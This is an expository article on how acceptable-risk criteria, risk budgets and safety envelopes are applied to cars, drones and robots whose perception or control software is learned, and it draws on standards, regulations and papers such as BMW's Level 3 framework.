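# Acceptable risk as a design target for physical systems controlled by learned AI

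## What acceptable risk means for a machine with learned parts

Acceptable risk is the highest level of risk at which a society lets people use a machine. The idea is much older than computing, and engineers have for decades designed aircraft and cars so that failures such as cracked wings and faulty brakes stay rarer than an agreed figure. Cars, aircraft, robots and medical devices now also carry software trained on data, and its error rate never reaches zero. Someone has to decide how much risk such a machine may carry, and engineers then have to build it to stay within that limit.

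### The control loop and its learned parts

A cyber-physical system is a machine in which software reads sensors and drives physical actuators in a closed loop. *Closing the gaps* (Burton and McDermid, 2023), a study of how to assure and regulate automated driving, divides the loop into four steps: sense, understand, decide and act. In a self-driving car, cameras, radar and lidar (which measures distance with laser light) record the surroundings. Perception software turns the recordings into a list of objects with positions and speeds, a planner chooses a path, and the steering and brakes carry it out. By then the car has moved, so the sensors record a new scene, and the loop repeats many times a second.

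A learned component is a part of the software whose behaviour comes from training on data rather than from written rules. Learned components are usually used in the second step, because nobody has written rules that reliably pick out a pedestrian from an array of pixels. Training can also produce a controller, which maps the state of the surroundings to an action, and some designs use a single model for everything from camera to steering wheel. Burton and McDermid do not cover these end-to-end designs because too many questions about them are still open.

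A learned part's place in the control loop matters because its errors affect the steps that follow. If the perception software fails to detect a pedestrian, the planner plans as if no one were there, and the car doesn't brake for the pedestrian even if its brakes work perfectly.

### From hazard to risk

A hazard is a state or behaviour of the machine that can lead to harm. ISO/IEC Guide 51, the international guide for people who write safety standards, defines harm as injury to people, or damage to their health, to property or to the environment. In *A Review of Conceptualizations of Safety and Risk in Current Automated Driving Regulation*, Nolte, Brettin and colleagues (2025) trace how a hazard leads to harm for a pedestrian. A collision is possible wherever cars and people share a road, but it becomes an immediate danger only when a car fails to slow down near a person. Even then, someone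 may swerve or jump clear. If nobody does, the person is harmed, and the injury can range from a bruise to death.

Exposure is how often the machine is in a situation where a given hazard can arise, and controllability is how easily a driver or bystander can still prevent an accident.

Risk combines all of this. In its most compact form it is expected harm: multiply the probability of each harmful outcome by its severity, then add up the products. That requires a common scale for a broken arm and a death, so engineers often keep the classes of injury apart and count events per hour or per mile instead. Werling, Faller and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Integrity Framework for Automated Driving*, who describe the methods behind BMW's first "eyes-off" system for motorway traffic jams, calculate the rate for a sudden event as a product:

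*injury rate = rate of the situation × probability of hazardous behaviour in it × probability that a collision follows × probability that the collision injures someone*

Suppose, with invented figures, that a pedestrian steps into a car's path once in 1,000 hours, that the detector misses 1 such pedestrian in 10,000, that half the misses end in a collision, and that half the collisions injure someone. The injury rate is then 2.5 × 10⁻⁸ per hour, or one injury in 40 million hours. If the same car, with the same software, drives on a street where somebody steps out every hour, the rate rises a thousandfold. Nobody can therefore judge the risk from a detector's error rate without knowing where the machine will run.

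Engineers fix an operational design domain, which is the set of places, speeds, weather and other conditions in which a system is designed to operate. Werling and colleagues give the example of a car that drives itself in traffic jams on German motorways at up to 60 km/h, by day, by night and in tunnels, but not in rain or at construction sites. They think changing this definition is usually the most powerful way to cut risk. It depends on the machine correctly detecting whether it is inside its domain, and a learned component may have to do the detecting. In *The Necessity of a Holistic Safety Evaluation Framework for AI-Based Automation Features*, Abbaspour, Mahadevan and colleagues (2026) consider a driver-assistance function that permits hands-off driving on suitable roads. If the perception software wrongly classes a road as suitable, the function switches on and the driver lets go of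 the wheel while still needing to steer, even though nothing in the car has broken.

Residual risk is the risk that remains after all safety measures are in place. Engineers judge it against a risk acceptance criterion, which is a rule or number.

The unit of risk should be chosen with care, because a slow machine looks safer per hour than per mile. Werling and colleagues use illustrative accident figures for human drivers of 140 severe injuries and 10 deaths in a billion hours, or 1.5 × 10⁻⁷ severe or fatal injuries per hour. At 30 miles an hour, that is one severe or fatal injury every 200 million miles. At 15 miles an hour, the same hourly rate means one every 100 million miles, which is twice the risk per mile.

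### "Tolerable", "acceptable" and "not unreasonable"

Guide 51 defines safety in terms of "tolerable risk". The National Academies' *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025), a report by a US expert committee, describes this as the level of risk that society accepts in a particular context; the same aircraft can have one level in commercial service and another in military use. The two main safety standards for road vehicles instead define safety as the absence of "unreasonable risk". ISO 26262 covers faults in electrical and electronic systems, and ISO 21448 covers hazards that arise without any fault, from gaps in the specification or limits in what sensors and software can do. All of these definitions allow some risk to remain, provided it is small enough.

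Salem, Kirschbaum and colleagues treat acceptable, tolerable and reasonable as synonyms in *Risk Management Core* (2024). Under ISO 26262, engineers grade each hazard for severity, exposure and controllability, look up the matching integrity level in a table, from A (lowest) to D (highest), and apply the measures prescribed for that level. Salem and colleagues object that the standard gives no figure for the risk that should remain or for how much each measure reduces it. This omission did little damage when a human was driving, because the driver could overrule the system and human ability served as an implicit benchmark. Without a driver, someone has to supply the missing criterion, and EU rules assign that task to the manufacturer. Guide 51's definition of harm also includes damage to property and the environment, while the two road-vehicle standards concentrate on physical injury.

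The law also contains contradictions, and Nolte and colleagues found the worst in Germany's regulation on permits for autonomous vehicles, which sets three different targets. One paragraph requires authorities to revoke a permit if they cannot rule out hazards to life and limb, a zero-risk standard that, taken literally, would ban every automated vehicle. Another paragraph tolerates danger up to the general level of local traffic, and an annex calls for evidence that the vehicle is safer than human drivers. The UN and EU texts are more consistent. They class a risk as unreasonable if it exceeds that of a competently and carefully driven manual vehicle, though neither defines risk itself. Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 similarly requires automated vehicles to be at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers.

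### Four rules for drawing the line

Abbaspour and colleagues list four principles on which developers can base an acceptance criterion under ISO 21448.

The first, as low as reasonably practicable (ALARP), comes from British safety law. The Health and Safety Executive (HSE), which regulates workplace safety in Great Britain, divides risk into three regions. HSE's *Reducing Risks, Protecting People*, published in 2001, puts the upper boundary at a yearly risk of death of 1 in 1,000 for workers and 1 in 10,000 for the public, and the lower boundary at 1 in a million. Above the upper boundary, whoever creates the risk must reduce it almost regardless of cost. Below the lower one, HSE calls the risk "broadly acceptable", and established good practice is normally enough. In between, the risk is "tolerable", which HSE distinguishes from acceptable, only if the operator has taken every further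 measure whose cost is not grossly disproportionate to its benefit. HSE's *Guidance on ALARP Decisions in COMAH*, a since-withdrawn text for inspectors of major chemical hazards, illustrates what "grossly" can mean. It valued a prevented death at about £1.65 million in 2008 and mentioned a suggested upper limit of 10 for the ratio of cost to benefit. On those figures, a measure that prevents 0.1 expected deaths is worth £165,000, and an operator close to the upper boundary might have to spend up to £1.65 million on it. In 2025 HSE announced that it was reviewing its ALARP guidelines for inspectors and republishing the three-region framework, with no intention of changing its principles.

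Under the rule "globally at least as good", known by its French abbreviation GAMAB, a new system must be at least as safe overall as the comparable system already in use. "Globally" means the new system may be worse in one respect if it makes up for this in another.

The principle of minimum endogenous mortality limits how much a new technical system may add to the risk of death for the people least likely to die, older children in developed countries. European railway engineers customarily put that risk at 2 in 10,000 per year and let a new system add at most 1 in 100,000, regardless of how safe its predecessor was.

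Positive risk balance requires a new system to cause less harm overall than what it replaces. Werling and colleagues write it as an inequality, *k* × λ(system) < λ(human), where λ is the rate of injuries per hour and *k* is a safety factor greater than 1. The inequality must hold separately for injuries of any kind, for severe or fatal injuries, and for deaths. They exclude crashes that other road users cause and the system cannot prevent. The human rate has to come from the same operational design domain, so confining a car to easy roads can make its target stricter, because people also crash less on those roads.

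The same machine can pass one of these rules and fail another. For someone who spends 500 hours a year in an automated car, minimum endogenous mortality would permit 2 × 10⁻⁸ deaths per hour, assuming for simplicity that any death is that person's own. The illustrative human figure above is 1 × 10⁻⁸. A car twice as deadly as the drivers it replaces would therefore just pass minimum endogenous mortality but fail positive risk balance. It would also fall well below HSE's upper boundary for the public, which works out at 2 × 10⁻⁷ per hour, although its maker would still have to show that no reasonable further measure was available.

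### Why trained software strains older safety engineering

In traditional safety engineering, engineers specify what each part must do, build it, test it against the specification and repair every deviation they find. Each of these steps is harder when the part is a trained model.

The first difficulty with a learned component is specifying what it should do. Burton and McDermid use the term "semantic gap" for the difference between what people intend a system to do and what they have managed to specify. For example, the instruction "brake for pedestrians" becomes unclear when a person crouches to tie a shoe or walks along behind a sheet of plywood. In a learned component, the training examples take the place of the definition nobody could write. But as the National Academies committee observes, many projects reuse data collected for another purpose, which makes it hard to tell what the examples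 cover.

Errors also remain after training. Training adjusts millions or billions of numerical parameters to reduce the model's errors on the examples, but it rarely eliminates them, and even a model that made no errors on the examples could still get new images wrong. The committee contrasts an error rate of 5 per cent, which it calls excellent on the image-recognition benchmark ImageNet, with the failure rates below 10⁻⁹ that engineers expect of critical subsystems. The comparison is rough because the 5 per cent is a share of unrelated still pictures, while functional-safety engineers usually state failure rates per hour of operation, and a car captures many images of the same pedestrian. *A causal model of safety assurance for machine learning* (2022) accordingly requires a pedestrian detector to be accurate enough over a sequence of images to avoid collisions. Repeated images help, but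 they help less if whatever hid the pedestrian in the first image is still there in later ones. Even with generous allowance for these differences, the gap is wide, and the committee judges it essentially impossible to close through statistical learning alone.

A network can also fail silently. A broken wire typically produces a missing or impossible signal, which a simple check can catch. A network that receives an image unlike anything in its training data still returns an answer in the normal format, and it is hard to determine with existing methods whether the training data covered that image. Engineers can't find such blind spots by inspecting the parameters either. The failures can also be strange. The committee reproduces a case in which a network labeled a school bus an ostrich after a change to the image that was invisible to the human eye.

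Werling and colleagues see the last stage, repairing each deviation, as the main obstacle to using ISO 26262 for automated driving. Their example is a requirement that the car detect a pedestrian within 50 m and locate that person to within 1 m along the direction of travel. The requirement is clear, but no current perception system can meet it every time. Engineers who test intensively enough will always find violations. They can improve the detector, but they can never be certain that it will work under the next new combination of light, weather, clothing and background. A procedure that requires them to fix every known error before release would therefore never end.

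Retraining on the failed cases is not a clean fix either. A programmer who corrects a faulty rule can often see which cases the correction affects, but a neural network uses the same parameters for a vast range of images, so an adjustment for one failure can change the output on others. *A causal model of safety assurance for machine learning* therefore describes assurance as a "global optimization" of properties that may conflict. For example, a more sensitive detector misses fewer pedestrians but also makes the vehicle brake for shadows.

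Older practice has one precedent for parts that nobody can make perfect. ISO 26262 accepts that hardware fails at random and lets engineers include the failure rate in their calculations. Werling and colleagues in effect extend this treatment to perception: some deviations from the requirements may remain, provided that engineers have identified them, measured them and included them in the total risk. The analogy is limited because engineers know a good deal about how a resistor ages, whereas a detector's miss rate depends on the scene and may change with the season or the city.

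### Uncertainty from chance and uncertainty from ignorance

A measured miss rate is uncertain in two ways. Aleatoric uncertainty comes from chance. For example, nobody can predict whether a pedestrian will step out in the next minute, and more data would not change that. Epistemic uncertainty comes from ignorance and shrinks as knowledge grows. Werling and colleagues treat each miss by a detector as a matter of chance, and the true probability of a miss as an unknown that they can estimate better with more data.

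If three sensors each face 1,000 representative encounters with pedestrians, one might miss nobody, another one person and the third two people. The first sensor's record doesn't prove that it is perfect. If every miss probability between 0 and 1 counts as equally likely before the test, the best estimate afterwards is (misses + 1) / (trials + 2), which gives 1/1002, 2/1002 and 3/1002. A million encounters without a miss would lower the first estimate to about one in a million because the engineers would know more about the sensor, even though the sensor itself had not changed. A good part of the dispute over acceptable risk is about how much they must know before they put the machine on the road.

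Both kinds of uncertainty can be included in a calculation as long as someone has thought of what might go wrong. Burton and McDermid add ontological uncertainty, an extreme form of ignorance in which a model lacks some relevant aspect of the world. The model can't give a probability for a situation it leaves out, and they conclude that only measures from outside the system can deal with it.

Engineers and regulators hold four views on what to design for. Some would set a numerical limit on risk and divide it among the hazards. Others would confine the learned component within a certified safety envelope. A third group would accept any system that does better than what it replaces, and a fourth would require a reasoned case because they think no single number is enough. They disagree about whether anyone can show a very low failure rate, whether an envelope holds when perception is learned,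 whether there is always a safe state to fall back to, and who bears the risk and who decides.

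## First view: set a numerical limit and divide it among the hazards

On the first view, engineers start by setting a maximum number of serious injuries per hour of operation. They divide that number among everything that could go wrong, and keep subdividing it until the people who train the pedestrian detector know how many pedestrians it may miss.

The best reason to work this way is that it separates a value judgement from an engineering question. Deciding how many injuries a society should accept is a value judgement, and people who train neural networks have no special authority to make it. Whether a particular detector stays within that limit is an engineering question, which public consultation can't answer. If nobody states a limit, somebody still makes the value judgement, for example by choosing how confident the detector must be before the car brakes, and people outside the team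 never find out. In *Bounding the Black Box*, Levy and Perl (2026) propose certifying AI systems against a published failure rate, which they compare to a speed limit. A country that sets a speed limit implicitly accepts the accidents that still happen below it, and they think an explicit figure is more honest.

With numbers, outsiders can also add up the shares, see whether the total exceeds the limit, and dispute one entry, such as how often people step into the road, without reopening the rest. The teams need numbers too, because "safe enough" is no use as a specification to a group that builds only the brakes.

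Without a limit on total risk, a machine's permitted risk can grow with its number of hazards. The road-vehicle standard ISO 26262, for example, states no figure for the risk that should remain. Werling and colleagues infer that its strictest grade implies a limit on the order of 10⁻⁸ per hour, and note that this limit is the same for every hazard, however many there are. A machine with fifty such hazards could therefore carry ten times the risk of a machine with five, and both would comply.

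### From a limit for the machine to a target for one part

The limit can come from any of the acceptance rules in the previous section. *Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk* (Betschinske, Schrimpf and colleagues, 2025) works through an example from ISO 21448, the standard for hazards that arise without a fault. In the example, an automatic emergency braking system can cause a rear-end collision by braking needlessly. Engineers divide the distance that all vehicles drive in a year by the number of rear-end collisions, and require the average distance between needless brakings to be longer than the result. This limit is strict in that most needless braking doesn't cause a collision, but lenient in that it assumes the system prevents every rear-end collision, which real systems don't do.

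Next, engineers list the incidents that could injure someone and sort them by severity, with a separate limit for each class of injury. Each incident type gets a share of the limit, its risk budget. The shares have to satisfy

*(e₁ × p₁ × s₁) + (e₂ × p₂ × s₂) + … + (eₙ × pₙ × sₙ) ≤ R*

Here *R* is the limit in injuries per hour. For each hazard, *e* is the exposure in encounters per hour, *p* is the probability that the machine mishandles an encounter, and *s* is the probability that a mishandled encounter injures someone that badly. If *b* is the budget for one hazard, the machine may mishandle at most a fraction *b* / (*e* × *s*) of its encounters with that hazard.

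Suppose, as an invented example, that the limit is 10⁻⁷ serious injuries per hour, and pedestrians in the car's path get 20 per cent of it, or 2 × 10⁻⁸. If the car meets such a pedestrian once in 100 hours, this share allows 2 × 10⁻⁶ serious injuries per encounter. If half of all missed brakings seriously injure the pedestrian, the detector and brakes together may fail in 4 × 10⁻⁶ of encounters, or one in 250,000. If the car drives more slowly and only 5 per cent of missed brakings cause serious injury, the detector and brakes may fail in 4 × 10⁻⁵ of encounters, or one in 25,000. Driving more slowly therefore makes the permitted failure rate ten times higher without any change to the neural network.

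Engineers then divide the limit of one in 250,000 between the detector and the brakes. They don't need to know whether the two failures are related, because the probability that at least one occurs is never more than the sum of their separate probabilities. When engineers credit a backup sensor, they multiply the separate failure probabilities instead, which is right only if the failures are independent.

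Even experts can get this calculation wrong. *On Quantification for SOTIF Validation of Automated Driving Systems* (Putze, Westhofen and colleagues, 2023) describes a problem with an example in ISO 21448, which derives a target for one kind of hazardous behaviour by tracing the whole permitted rate for a harm back along a single chain of causes. A harm usually has several such chains. In the paper's example, a sheet of ice falls from a truck. The car behind might be driving too close, or it might see the ice and swerve badly. If engineers give each behaviour the whole limit, the car can reach twice the limit while passing both checks. The paper replaces the single product with a sum over every known combination of triggering condition, behaviour and event.

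They also object to treating exposure as a value that engineers can look up, because the software's own decisions change *e*. A car that tends to take motorways, or that works only when it has a vehicle to follow, will spend more time behind trucks. The developer therefore has to measure *e* for this system or explain why an estimate from human drivers is adequate.

For hazards that last, such as following a truck for an hour, the same calculation uses the share of driving time spent in the situation and the hourly failure rate during it. Werling and colleagues treat the two kinds of hazard separately because a failure while following the truck is immediately dangerous, whereas a detector failure on an empty road harms nobody.

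### The Quantitative Risk Norm

Warg, Johansson and colleagues (2020), in *The Quantitative Risk Norm*, turned this into a method for automated driving. They argue that the hazard analysis in ISO 26262 doesn't directly suit a car without a driver, partly because such a car can meet too many situations for anyone to grade one by one. They instead set a maximum frequency for each class of consequence, then assign types of incident to the classes.

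Krook, Selvaraj and colleagues, two of whom worked at the Swedish driving-software company Zenseact, show what this looks like for pedestrians. In *A Formal-Methods Approach to Provide Evidence in Automated-Driving Safety Cases* (2022) they use impact speed as a stand-in for severity, since the two are closely related, and set a minimum average time between impacts in each speed band. They base the norms on Swedish injury statistics and an estimate of total hours driven. They also assume that a pedestrian appears in the road once in 1,000 hours on urban roads with a speed of 50 km/h, and once in 10,000 hours on urban roads with a speed of 70 km/h. Dividing the time between pedestrians by the norm gives the share of encounters that may end in such an impact:

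| Impact speed | Minimum average time between impacts | Permitted share of encounters, 50 km/h road | Permitted share of encounters, 70 km/h road |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 10 km/h | 100,000 hours | 1 in 100 | 1 in 10 |
| 10 to 20 km/h | 1 million hours | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 100 |
| 20 to 30 km/h | 10 million hours | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 1,000 |
| 30 to 40 km/h | 100 million hours | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 10,000 |
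| Above 40 km/h | 1 billion hours | 1 in 1 million | 1 in 100,000 |

The norm can limit how a finished car drives. Krook and colleagues give an example from earlier work by Rodrigues de Campos and others. Suppose simulations show that a car travelling at 60 km/h on the 70 km/h road hits 5 per cent of the pedestrians it meets, with an impact speed between 10 and 20 km/h. If it meets one pedestrian every 10,000 hours, it has such an impact every 200,000 hours, five times as often as the norm allows. The car has to go slower on that road until its braking improves. The same group calls this precautionary safety, because the car slows down for what might happen, even if the road is empty. In *A Methodology for Runtime Assessment of the Quantitative Risk Norm for ADSs*, Gyllenhammar, de Campos and colleagues want the car to do this assessment itself while driving, from its current abilities and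 the conditions around it.

Krook and colleagues' own method works in the other direction, starting from the norm and deriving requirements for parts that don't exist yet. They describe the car as three components that sense, plan and act, and write an assumption for each in formal logic. For instance, the estimated position of a pedestrian within sensor range may be wrong by no more than a fixed distance. They then suppose there is a computer-checked proof that the car hits nobody if every assumption holds. An impact therefore requires a broken assumption, so if the three components together break their assumptions in at most 1 encounter in 100, at most 1 in 100 ends in an impact. The sensing team can test its share of that limit on recorded drives, without a complete car.

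The drawback is that every broken assumption counts as a collision, though many would end in a hard stop or have no effect. A broken assumption could also lead to an impact at any speed, so the bottom row of the table applies unless the engineers can show that some failures lead only to slow impacts. On the 50 km/h road, the three components must then share a limit of one failure in a million encounters, rather than one in a hundred. The proof also doesn't cover pedestrians who behave differently from its assumptions, which Krook and colleagues leave to separate validation. They illustrate the argument with simple abstract models and report no trial on a real vehicle.

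### BMW's traffic-jam system

Werling and colleagues give the most detailed account of the method applied to a product, BMW's first Level 3 system, in which the driver may look away but must take over on request. They warn that they sacrificed realism for clarity in their examples, particularly in the numbers, so all the figures that follow are illustrations.

Their limit is the positive risk balance from the previous section. At the start of the project, they reserve a provisional share of it for each hazard that needs attention. Some hazards need none, such as a tree falling between the car and the vehicle ahead. They estimate that this happens 6 × 10⁻⁹ times per hour and causes a severe injury in one case out of ten. Even if the car never reacts, the result is 6 × 10⁻¹⁰ severe injuries per hour, or 0.4 per cent of the illustrative limit of 1.5 × 10⁻⁷, so they accept the risk. In another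 example, they consider letting the car change lanes by itself. This would require a failure rate that looks unrealistically low with the planned sensors, so they advise against offering the function.

The hazards between these extremes take the most work. Suppose the car ahead steers around a vehicle that has stopped halfway between two lanes. A following car that stays in the middle of its lane will hit the stopped vehicle. This situation arises once in 50 hours, and one such collision in ten is fatal, so a car that never reacted would cause 2 × 10⁻³ deaths per hour. Werling and colleagues allow the scenario 10⁻⁹ deaths per hour, a tenth of the illustrative human death rate, which means the car may fail in 5 × 10⁻⁷ of these encounters, or one in two million. No single sensor is that reliable, so they have three different sensors vote on whether to brake.

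The engineers then use a stochastic simulation to check whether the design meets its budget. A computer draws a random speed for the car, a random position for the obstacle, and random distances at which each sensor notices it, all from distributions fitted to data. If the car hits the obstacle, the computer calculates the impact speed and looks up how likely an injury is at that speed. After 100,000 draws, the average is 5.6 × 10⁻⁵ severe or fatal injuries per encounter. At one encounter every 50 hours, this gives 1.1 × 10⁻⁶ per hour, which is more than seven times the limit for the entire car, of which this scenario was allotted only a share.

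A sensitivity analysis traces the risk mainly to the car's speed. More accurate steering and braking would hardly help. The sensors take time to confirm an object before they trigger the brakes, but removing this delay would make the car brake unnecessarily more often. With a lower top speed, the system would seldom be available to the driver. Fleet data show that obstacles of this kind appear where the neighbouring lane is congested. The engineers therefore limit how much faster the car may drive than traffic in that lane, and set the limit so that the total risk stays within the budget.

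The budget helped the engineers choose among several plausible improvements. Without the calculation, they could easily have spent a year on steering accuracy. Fixing one hazard can also worsen another, as with the braking delay, and common units let them compare the two. They move shares of the budget between hazards as data arrive, within limits, and report that risk estimates usually fall from one round to the next but sometimes jump when real data replace an assumption.

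The arithmetic excludes programming errors, however, because no statistical method for validating software reliability is broadly accepted. BMW handled these errors by following the development procedures that ISO 26262 prescribes. The total therefore estimates only the risk from imperfect perception and control. Programming errors add a further risk, which engineers have worked to reduce but have not measured. Werling and colleagues say that the framework supported the system's regulatory approval and that field monitoring found the system within expected norms, but their published account omits the real budgets, so readers can check the method but not how it was applied to the car.

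### Targets in aviation, drones and EU law

Aircraft designers sort failures into five classes, from no safety effect to catastrophic, and Putze and colleagues give the target for catastrophic failures as less than 10⁻⁹ per hour. European and American guidance on aircraft systems explains the origin of this target. Serious accidents used to happen about once per million flight hours, and aircraft systems caused roughly a tenth of them, a rate of 10⁻⁷ per hour. The regulators then assumed, admittedly arbitrarily, that an airliner has about 100 potentially catastrophic failure conditions. They divided the 10⁻⁷ equally among these conditions, so the 10⁻⁹ limit applies to each one rather than to the whole aircraft.

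People often forget this when they apply the aviation number to cars. As adopted in 2022, Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426, which governs the approval of fully automated vehicles, included an indicative figure of 10⁻⁷ deaths per hour of operation. This is a hundred times aviation's 10⁻⁹, but it covers all hazards together rather than each one separately. Divided among 100 hazards, it also comes to 10⁻⁹ each. The comparison is loose because the EU figure counts deaths, and one catastrophic failure in an airliner can kill hundreds of people. The EU figure isn't binding, and manufacturers may use another measure if they can show that it leads to no unreasonable risk. In their illustration, Werling and colleagues use a death rate a tenth as high for human drivers in motorway traffic jams, so a car could meet the EU figure there and still be far more dangerous than the drivers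 it replaces.

How often a drone may fail depends on how many people it could hit. JARUS, an international group of aviation authorities, wrote the Specific Operations Risk Assessment (SORA) for flights that are too risky for the simplest rules but don't need to meet the full requirements for an airliner. Its target for people on the ground is one death per million flight hours. Suppose, again with invented figures, that a crash kills someone in 1 case out of 1,000 over farmland and in 1 out of 10 over a city. The target then allows the operator to lose control of the drone once in 1,000 hours over the farmland, but only once in 100,000 hours over the city. Operators use tables based on the target instead of doing this calculation themselves. They look up a risk class from the drone's size and speed and the number of people below, adjust it for measures such as a parachute, and then look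 up how thoroughly they must show that the operation is reliable.

### Spending a risk budget along a path

In the methods described so far, engineers set the shares during design, but a controller can also divide a budget while the machine is moving. In chance-constrained planning, the planner searches for the path that takes the least time or energy while keeping the probability of a collision below a set limit. A robot's estimate of its own position is never exact, so any path near an obstacle carries some risk. The planner splits the permitted risk among the steps of the path, and each step's share determines how far the robot must stay from obstacles during that step.

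An equal split is simple but wastes permitted risk on steps that don't need it. For example, a robot might be allowed to hit something on 1 journey in 1,000, over ten steps, with a position error that follows a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 20 cm. An equal split allows a risk of 1 in 10,000 per step, so the robot has to plan for a clearance of 74 cm everywhere and can't use a gap that leaves it 65 cm. If the step through the gap instead gets 91 per cent of the budget and each of the other nine steps gets 1 per cent, the permitted risk for the journey stays the same, but the gap needs only 62 cm. The other steps then need 85 cm, which doesn't restrict the robot in an open hall.

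In 2008, Masahiro Ono and Brian Williams published iterative risk allocation, a method for finding such a split automatically. The planner starts with equal shares and computes the best path. It then moves unused risk from the steps where the robot stays far from obstacles to the steps where the required clearance forced a detour, and plans again. They compared this to a racing driver, who saves more time by taking a risk at a corner than by taking the same risk on the straight.

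The calculation needs a trustworthy distribution for the errors, which learned components rarely come with, so more recent planners take it from data. In *Safe Planning in Dynamic Environments using Conformal Prediction* (2023), Lars Lindemann and colleagues measure a trained model's errors in predicting the movements of pedestrians or vehicles it had not seen in training. They then draw a circle around each new prediction, large enough to have contained the true position in a chosen share of those cases, and the planner avoids the circles. The errors need not be normally distributed, but the pedestrians must behave like those in the recordings and must not change their behaviour in response to the robot.

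Neither kind of planner can account for a pedestrian whom the perception software has missed, so the hourly calculation has to include a budget for missed detections. The planner's budget also applies to each plan rather than each hour. A car that draws up a new plan ten times a second makes 36,000 plans an hour. If each plan is allowed a 1 in 1,000 chance of collision, the allowances add up to 36 collisions per hour. The real rate would be far lower, because the plans overlap and the car corrects itself, but the planner's guarantee alone can't support a useful hourly limit.

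### A figure from the regulator and a test by the developer

Levy and Perl want to formally separate value judgement from engineering. In the first stage, a public authority sets the highest failure probability it will accept and the range of disturbances (glare, noise, a scratched lens) under which the system has to stay within that limit. In the second stage, the developer runs a statistical test, which the system passes if an upper bound on its failure probability is no higher than the published limit. Anyone can repeat the test with the same two settings to confirm or overturn the certificate. Testers don't need access to the network's internals, and the developer runs the test again after an update.

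The test uses two existing tools, RoMA and its extension gRoMA. RoMA takes one input, such as a photograph of a pedestrian, and makes many slightly disturbed copies. For each copy, it records the network's highest confidence in any wrong answer. It checks whether these scores follow a normal distribution and, if they don't, rescales them and checks again. It then uses the fitted curve to calculate how often a disturbed copy would push confidence in a wrong answer over the threshold. gRoMA repeats this for a random set of correctly classified pictures, averages the results, and uses Hoeffding's inequality to add a margin for sampling error.

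The estimate depends on the far end of the fitted curve. Levy and Perl use aviation's 10⁻⁹ per hour in their example, an emergency-braking camera. In a normal distribution, a probability of 10⁻⁹ lies about six standard deviations from the mean, but a sample of 1,000 values will rarely contain one more than four away. The check for normality can therefore confirm the curve's shape only in the middle. The accuracy figures Levy and Perl cite don't settle whether the curve holds further out. In one comparison, the tool estimated a language model's robustness at 94.44 per cent when the true value was 94.61. That is impressive, but the error is more than a million times larger than 10⁻⁹. Hoeffding's inequality also requires about 2 × 10¹⁸ samples to narrow the margin for sampling error to 10⁻⁹ at 99 per cent confidence.

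The regulator's limit is per hour, but the test gives a probability per disturbed picture, the same mismatch as with the ImageNet error rate in the previous section. Getting from pictures to injuries requires the exposure and the probability of harm, as in the budget formula. Levy and Perl weight each disturbance by how often the car meets it, but this doesn't convert a rate per picture into a rate per hour. The test also leaves out pedestrians whom the network misses in clear conditions, because it starts from correctly classified pictures.

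Levy and Perl acknowledge several of the limits. When the scores don't fit a normal distribution, the formal guarantee no longer holds, and the developer has to certify a narrower range of conditions or count every case, which is feasible only for small networks. Random sampling can miss a small pocket of inputs on which the network fails badly. Conditions outside the agreed range aren't covered at all. They present the braking camera as a proof of concept and report no test results for it. The first stage of their proposal, a published limit that a developer can't quietly adjust, is useful even if a better test replaces the second stage.

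### Missing hazards and arbitrary shares

Critics of risk budgets say that the total omits any hazard nobody thought of, even though that hazard may still injure people. Werling and colleagues concede that they know of no method that can claim to find every hazard, even for a car that drives itself only in traffic jams. The critics also say that the shares are arbitrary. Aviation's figure of 100 failure conditions was indeed a guess, and Krook and colleagues say they assigned the shares for sensing, planning and acting arbitrarily.

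The second complaint is weaker. If the shares add up to no more than the limit and the machine stays within each one, the total risk is within the limit no matter how anyone chose the shares. A bad split wastes money, because one team struggles with an impossible target while another has room to spare, but engineers can correct that by moving some of the second team's allowance to the first. They need a rule about whose risk they may move, because pedestrians might reasonably object to taking on risk from passengers even if the total stays the same.

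Missing hazards are harder to deal with. One remedy is to list outcomes instead of causes, as the Quantitative Risk Norm does. The category "an impact with a pedestrian at 20 to 30 km/h" includes every such impact, whether or not anyone foresaw its cause. This makes the top level of the list complete, but engineers still derive the targets for individual components from the causes they know about.

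So engineers also reserve part of the limit for hazards they have not listed. In the invented example above, they might give 80 per cent of the limit to known hazards and keep 2 × 10⁻⁸ serious injuries per hour in reserve. The size of that reserve is a guess at release. If the fleet then drives for *T* hours without a serious injury from an unlisted cause, the formula that Werling and colleagues use for rare failures gives an estimated rate of 1/*T* for such injuries. This estimate falls to the size of the reserve after 50 million hours. A fleet of 100,000 cars that each drive themselves for 100 hours a year would take five years to drive that long.

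Field data offer more protection during those years than this suggests, because the hazards that could push the car over its limit are also the ones that appear soonest. An overlooked hazard that seriously injures someone every million hours would put the car at ten times its total limit, and this fleet would see about ten cases in the first year. BMW's framework provides for a team that works around the clock, reviews every emergency stop in the fleet, and can shut the system down on particular stretches of road. The warning may therefore come before anyone is hurt, but it may also come from the first injuries, and a manufacturer that relies on field data has to say so openly.

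The difficult case is a large number of rare hazards. A hundred unlisted hazards at 10⁻⁹ each would use up the limit, yet the fleet would meet any particular one only about once a century. Investigators would see roughly one serious injury a year, each with a different and apparently freak cause, and might dismiss every one as bad luck. They would notice the problem only if they compared the total number of injuries with the limit instead of waiting for a cause to recur.

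## Second view: confine the learned component within a certified safety envelope

A safety envelope is the set of states or actions within which engineers have shown, under stated assumptions, that a machine stays safe. Some engineers define the states the machine must never enter, such as being too close to an obstacle to stop, and add a small verified layer that blocks any command leading there. The layer works the same way whatever caused the bad command, so they don't have to depend on a list of everything that could go wrong. If the software had a hundred faults, each too rare for field data to reveal, each would still have to get past the same check before it hurt anyone.

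If the safety layer can always prevent dangerous actions, the learned component can be as capable and opaque as its designers like. Its mistakes cause only delay or discomfort, and nobody has to explain them before the machine is allowed to run. The National Academies committee found that learned components still fall short of safety-critical standards, but on the second view the machine can go into service before they meet those standards.

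Verification also becomes easier. Whether a car can still stop depends on its speed, its brakes and the distance ahead, far fewer factors than determine whether it is driving well. In *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems*, a tutorial on such layers, Hobbs, Mote and colleagues (2021) point out that the safety proof gets no harder as the main controller grows more complex, and that engineers need not repeat it when they change that controller, which saves a lot of work if the controller is a network retrained every few weeks.

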